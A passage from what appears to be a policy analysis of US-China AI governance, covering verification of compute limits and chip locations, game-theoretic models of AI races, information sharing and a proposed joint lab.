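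Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the amount needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take an eighth as much, or about 3,600 chip-days. A hundred chips could do that in 36 days, and they would fit in a container that looks like any other air-conditioned container.

The two governments could keep lowering the limit, but each cut would mean inspecting more sites, including smaller ones. Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into better algorithms and enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers. The ban would slow the decline if it worked, but it is the hardest part of their draft to check, because a researcher can devise an algorithm at home and write it on a sheet of paper.

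Spreading a training run over several sites creates a separate problem, because no single building would stand out. A group breaking the rules might put 1,000 chips in each of ten cities and train one model across all of them. Even if slow connections wasted 20 percent of the computing, the group would repeat the Kimi K2.5 run in three weeks. Newer training methods send updates between sites less often, which also weakens a rule limiting cable speeds.

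But each extra site gives investigators another chance. If they had a 20 percent chance of finding each of the ten sites, and one discovery did not depend on another, they would find at least one with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If the chance of detecting each site is 5 percent, the chance of detecting at least one of the ten falls to 40 percent. Ten sites also need more electricians, guards and engineers than one, and any of them might talk. Scattering training across sites is therefore a reason to rely less on satellites and do more to protect whistleblowers, though a Chinese technician who reported a secret site to foreigners would be taking an enormous risk.

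### Chips as a bargaining counter

Washington has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has changed the rules repeatedly. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and by August it was allowing sales again. That December Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for a share of the revenue. In November 2026 Washington tightened Chinese labs' access to data centres abroad. Chinese officials therefore have little reason to expect that the rules in force when an agreement is signed will last.

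Smuggling has made Americans want to know where their chips go. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks that exporters, independent auditors or the Commerce Department could introduce in about a year. The checks would cover where a chip is, who is using it, and whether that use is forbidden. Avellar and Grunewald think the methods could also help monitor an international agreement.

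A location check can use the speed of light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the computer times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip is at most

d = 200,000 × t / 2

kilometres away. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres. If the computer is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther off, but cannot make it seem closer. The check reveals only a rough location, not what the chip is doing or who has rented it.

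China already suspects that American chips contain hidden functions. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20 chip, and referred to American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips. Two months earlier, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Chinese authorities have also told users to remove Anthropic's models because of alleged flaws that allow American surveillance, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*.

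To Beijing, a location check that helps enforce an American export ban is the same equipment as one that helps verify a treaty. If Washington wants Chinese labs to accept such devices for safety, it should avoid using them to enforce export controls, perhaps by sending the readings to a joint body that cannot pass them to the Commerce Department. American officials who care more about stopping smuggling than about a treaty would hate that idea.

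### Who could build the device?

Nvidia's own attestation is the easiest place to start, but it is probably the hardest for China to accept, because Nvidia makes the chip and controls the keys. Beijing would assume that an American intelligence agency could pressure the company. American officials would have the same concern about a Huawei device in an OpenAI data centre. Relying on a company in a neutral country would be a difficult compromise, because the leading chip factories are in Taiwan, which is far from neutral between the two countries.

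A device that only calculates hashes doesn't need an advanced processor, so engineers could build it from older chips with large circuits, publish the design, and let both countries take samples apart under a microscope. Each side could also choose devices at random for destruction, as in the plans for checking nuclear warheads.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* starts from the harder assumption that there is no processor both sides trust. One solution would be for the host and the inspecting country each to supply a tap that reads the same cable and calculates a hash of the traffic. The hashes would differ if the host had rigged its tap to hide something, or if the foreign tap's hash were altered to smuggle out secrets. Only one of the taps has to be trustworthy, provided that the foreign tap has no other way to send information. To ensure that, the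 host would have to seal the foreign tap in a shielded enclosure and control everything that went in or out, including electricity.

The shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would be harder to build, because its computers would briefly hold real weights and training data. Afterwards, the lab would want to know that the machines had kept nothing. It could send each machine enough random data to fill its whole memory, then ask for a hash that the machine could calculate only if it still held all of that data. If the hash is correct and the machine has no hidden storage, it has no room left for the weights.

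Someone would have to look for that hidden storage, and neither government would accept the other's word that it had looked properly. In a joint trial like the one in 1988, American and Chinese engineers could take turns trying to cheat the instruments. Lucid's testbed already works roughly like this inside one country. If the engineers kept succeeding, both governments would find out before relying on the equipment to detect whether the other was training a dangerous model.

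## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

A government that could detect a rival's training runs would also learn roughly how far ahead or behind it was. In a simple mathematical model of an AI race, this knowledge can lead both sides to take more risks, although most arguments for sharing rest on the assumption that it calms them.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

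A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or the loss it feels when the rival wins. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. The rival therefore compares two expected payoffs:

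- letting the leader win: (1 − e) × s
- overtaking: just under s − D

The rival has no reason to overtake if (1 − e) × s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to

s ≤ D / e

The leader can therefore sustain a safety level of at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. This matches the rule Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.2 without giving the rival a reason to overtake, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 0.5, and the risk falls to 50 percent. The rival then expects a payoff of 0.3 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the rival would expect 0.42 from letting the leader win and almost 0.5 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

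Knowing the gap can thus lower the risk or raise it. Teams that find they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, while teams that find they are close have more. To see which effect is larger on average, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means skill matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the risk of disaster from their formulas in three cases.

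| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, so a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak. When teams know everyone's capability, the winner will be reckless whenever the top two are close, even if both are strong. But in the second row, where enmity is lower and skill matters less, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know in such cases and to keep it private when enmity is high or skill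 matters more. They also warn that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements need.

American and Chinese labs can't choose complete ignorance, because they know a lot about their own models and public tests show roughly where their rivals' released models stand. Their choice is between the last two columns and mainly concerns unreleased models. Full openness raises the risk by nine percentage points in the first row and lowers it by eleven in the second. The result applies only to information about a lab's capabilities, not to its safety methods or evidence that it keeps its promises.

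### When luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20. When m is low, cutting corners buys little extra chance of victory, so states are less willing to do it.

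This changes the conclusion about openness. In their main example, where enmity is high (0.9), public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. In a less decisive race, public knowledge is safer. Even without any luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give almost the same risk for private and public knowledge in this example, about 49 percent. The argument against openness is therefore weaker than their section title, "The curse of too much information", suggests.

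It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Labs can predict fairly well how a model will improve with more compute and data, which suggests the race is highly decisive, but an unexpected discovery could still let a weaker lab win. Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast when they would have a bomb, and they became more willing to take risks. If AI follows the same pattern, the United States and China should exchange information about their capabilities early, because sharing could become more dangerous as the finish gets closer.

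Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the Cold War to illustrate the danger of secrecy. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Reliable Soviet figures might have prevented some of this buildup. But the Soviet Union also publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the United States sped up its own space programme because it could see that it was close behind.

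These cases are consistent with the model, but they don't test it. The same two countries competed in both races, and missiles and satellites used much of the same technology, so it is debatable whether the gap was large in one race and small in the other.

### What the models leave out

The assumption of a single winner doesn't fit the current AI market, where several labs sell advanced models at once and the leader changes often. If coming second is tolerable, labs have less reason to cut corners. But a lab can cause harm without winning, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions also affect the risk, both states took less care, because each received only part of the benefit of its own caution.

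Safety work also does not always slow a lab down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as slowing progress and concludes that rivals will reduce it to the minimum they can get away with. That is plausible for a month of tests before a release, but less so for training on human ratings, which also makes models more useful. Customers may well pay more for an agent that obeys instructions.

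In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with maximum enmity considers defeat as bad as a disaster, and no outcome is worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead allows governments to consider a loss of control over AI much worse than losing to a rival. If they fear it enough, each government prefers to pause even if the other races. With less fear, both may prefer a joint pause but race because neither trusts the other. Roussel and colleagues also find that a leader has less reason to stop racing if it is sure it can win. Their preprint assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing, based on expert surveys, so it cannot show how governments would weigh the danger.

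These models cover accidents, but ignorance could also lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that uncertainty about the balance of power, and fear that it is shifting, could be severely destabilising. A government that can't see a rival's progress may assume the worst, as the US Air Force did. Secrecy could therefore make an attack on a laboratory more likely, even if it reduced the risk of an accident there.

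### When each side can check the other's promises

Suppose the teams in the two-team example can make agreements, and both promise complete safety. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader still wins, but its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 1, and its rival's rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The rival would be tempted to cheat, because it could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect a payoff of almost 0.8. If the leader can catch this in time and respond, the promise can hold. But if enmity is 1, the rival gets nothing from the agreement, because it considers a safe victory for the leader as bad as a disaster. It would need some other reason to sign, such as a share of the benefits.

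Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how good the checking must be for two countries that agree to pause. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and nobody stops it. If the other country catches a secret advance in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets only 1. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating stops paying when

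1 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

or when p is at least about 32 percent. Inspectors therefore don't have to be nearly perfect to deter a rational government, though one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

The agreement becomes harder to police over time, because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A country that is six months behind and starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up. If it starts two years later, it needs less than six, so inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of inspections extends that period to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Growing computing power is a real problem, but the exact dates mean little because Gan chose most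 of these values for illustration.

Close rivals have less time to respond in this model too. If the trailing country has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement is never worthwhile. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly assesses an agreement's stability by how much breaking it first would improve a country's chance of winning.

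Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets it might expose. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control treaties are rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to threaten the monitored country's security. A check that reports only whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit would show that a lab had kept its promise while revealing little about its secrets or how close the race was.

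### Publishing what rivals may already know

Fist and colleagues want American labs to voluntarily publish basic technical measures of AI progress. These would include how performance improves with more compute, how much of the improvement comes from better data or algorithms, and how well the labs' internal systems handle long tasks. As examples of earlier practice, they cite OpenAI's detailed description of GPT-3's design and training in 2020 and Google's similar research on the effects of compute and data in 2022.

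Fist and colleagues believe that rivals already know these general trends. If so, publishing the trends while leaving out recent breakthroughs would mainly help governments and independent researchers, who could prepare better for sudden progress.

It is less clear that rivals know everything on the list. When METR studied Anthropic's progress, Anthropic withheld what was driving its speed-up because disclosing it could show others how to go faster. Publishing that kind of detail could shrink the gap between two labs as well as reveal it. In the two-team example with enmity of 1, narrowing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the risk of disaster from 80 to 90 percent. In Gan's model, 81 percent of the trailing country's early progress comes from ideas spreading from the leader. That figure follows from his assumptions, not from measurement, but it suggests how much could depend on what the leader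 publishes.

Fist and colleagues also want each company to disclose how much of its AI research it has automated and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. They think the public interest outweighs the commercial harm. These figures would help a government notice dangerous acceleration, but they could also make a close rival hurry. Labs could report them confidentially to their own government, with only industry averages published. But there are only a few leading American labs, so each could remove its own figure from the average and learn a good deal about the others.

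Beijing would also have reason to doubt numbers that no outsider had checked, especially since the same proposal recommends extending the American lead to more than two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead makes the leader safer if enmity stays the same. But tighter chip controls and more spying on Chinese labs, which Fist and colleagues also recommend, would probably increase enmity.

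### A joint laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes to remove the gap between the two countries. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so they could in principle share every new one, but each would worry that the other was sharing an inferior model and hiding its best. The paper therefore proposes that the two governments merge a top lab from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and make the merged lab the best in the world. Both countries would then have the most advanced model without having to trust what the other chose to share.

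The lab would hire the best researchers from both countries and receive both governments' AI investments. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also take roughly equal shares of the computing power for running the models, since a country that could run far fewer copies would still be at a disadvantage.

Armstrong and colleagues' model offers some support for a joint lab, because merging teams usually reduces the risk and a shared project could reduce enmity. But a joint lab doesn't fully solve the problem of hidden models. Either country could also run a secret lab, staffed by people who had learned the joint lab's methods. The secret lab would start level with the best in the world and need only a small improvement to get ahead. In Gan's model, if any lead at all is decisive, no affordable amount of monitoring can deter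 equally matched rivals from advancing in secret. If a country needs a 12-month lead for a decisive advantage, monitoring can support an agreement for about a year. The joint lab would therefore still need inspectors to look for secret competitors, and would have to stay ahead of Google, Anthropic and every other lab outside the merger.

It would be even harder to persuade Washington to accept the equal division of computing power. Fist and colleagues estimate that American companies have access to about ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. If the same ratio applied to the chips used for running models, an equal split would require the United States to give up about 45 percent of its share. Both countries could also adapt the shared model for military use, so the lab might preserve the balance of power but make both militaries more dangerous.

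Governments have turned down less ambitious projects. Khrushchev rejected President Kennedy's proposal for a joint moon mission because he feared exposing Soviet defence secrets, according to ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race*. Brookings recommends that talks with China exclude access to American models and be limited to a modest exchange of technical practices.

A more limited bargain would leave both countries' labs separate. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the trailing country agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. For example, China might give up a risky kind of automated AI research in exchange for American advances in medicine. Neither side would have to reveal its best model. But China would have to accept staying behind in one area, and the United States would have to keep sharing after China had given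 up its main leverage.
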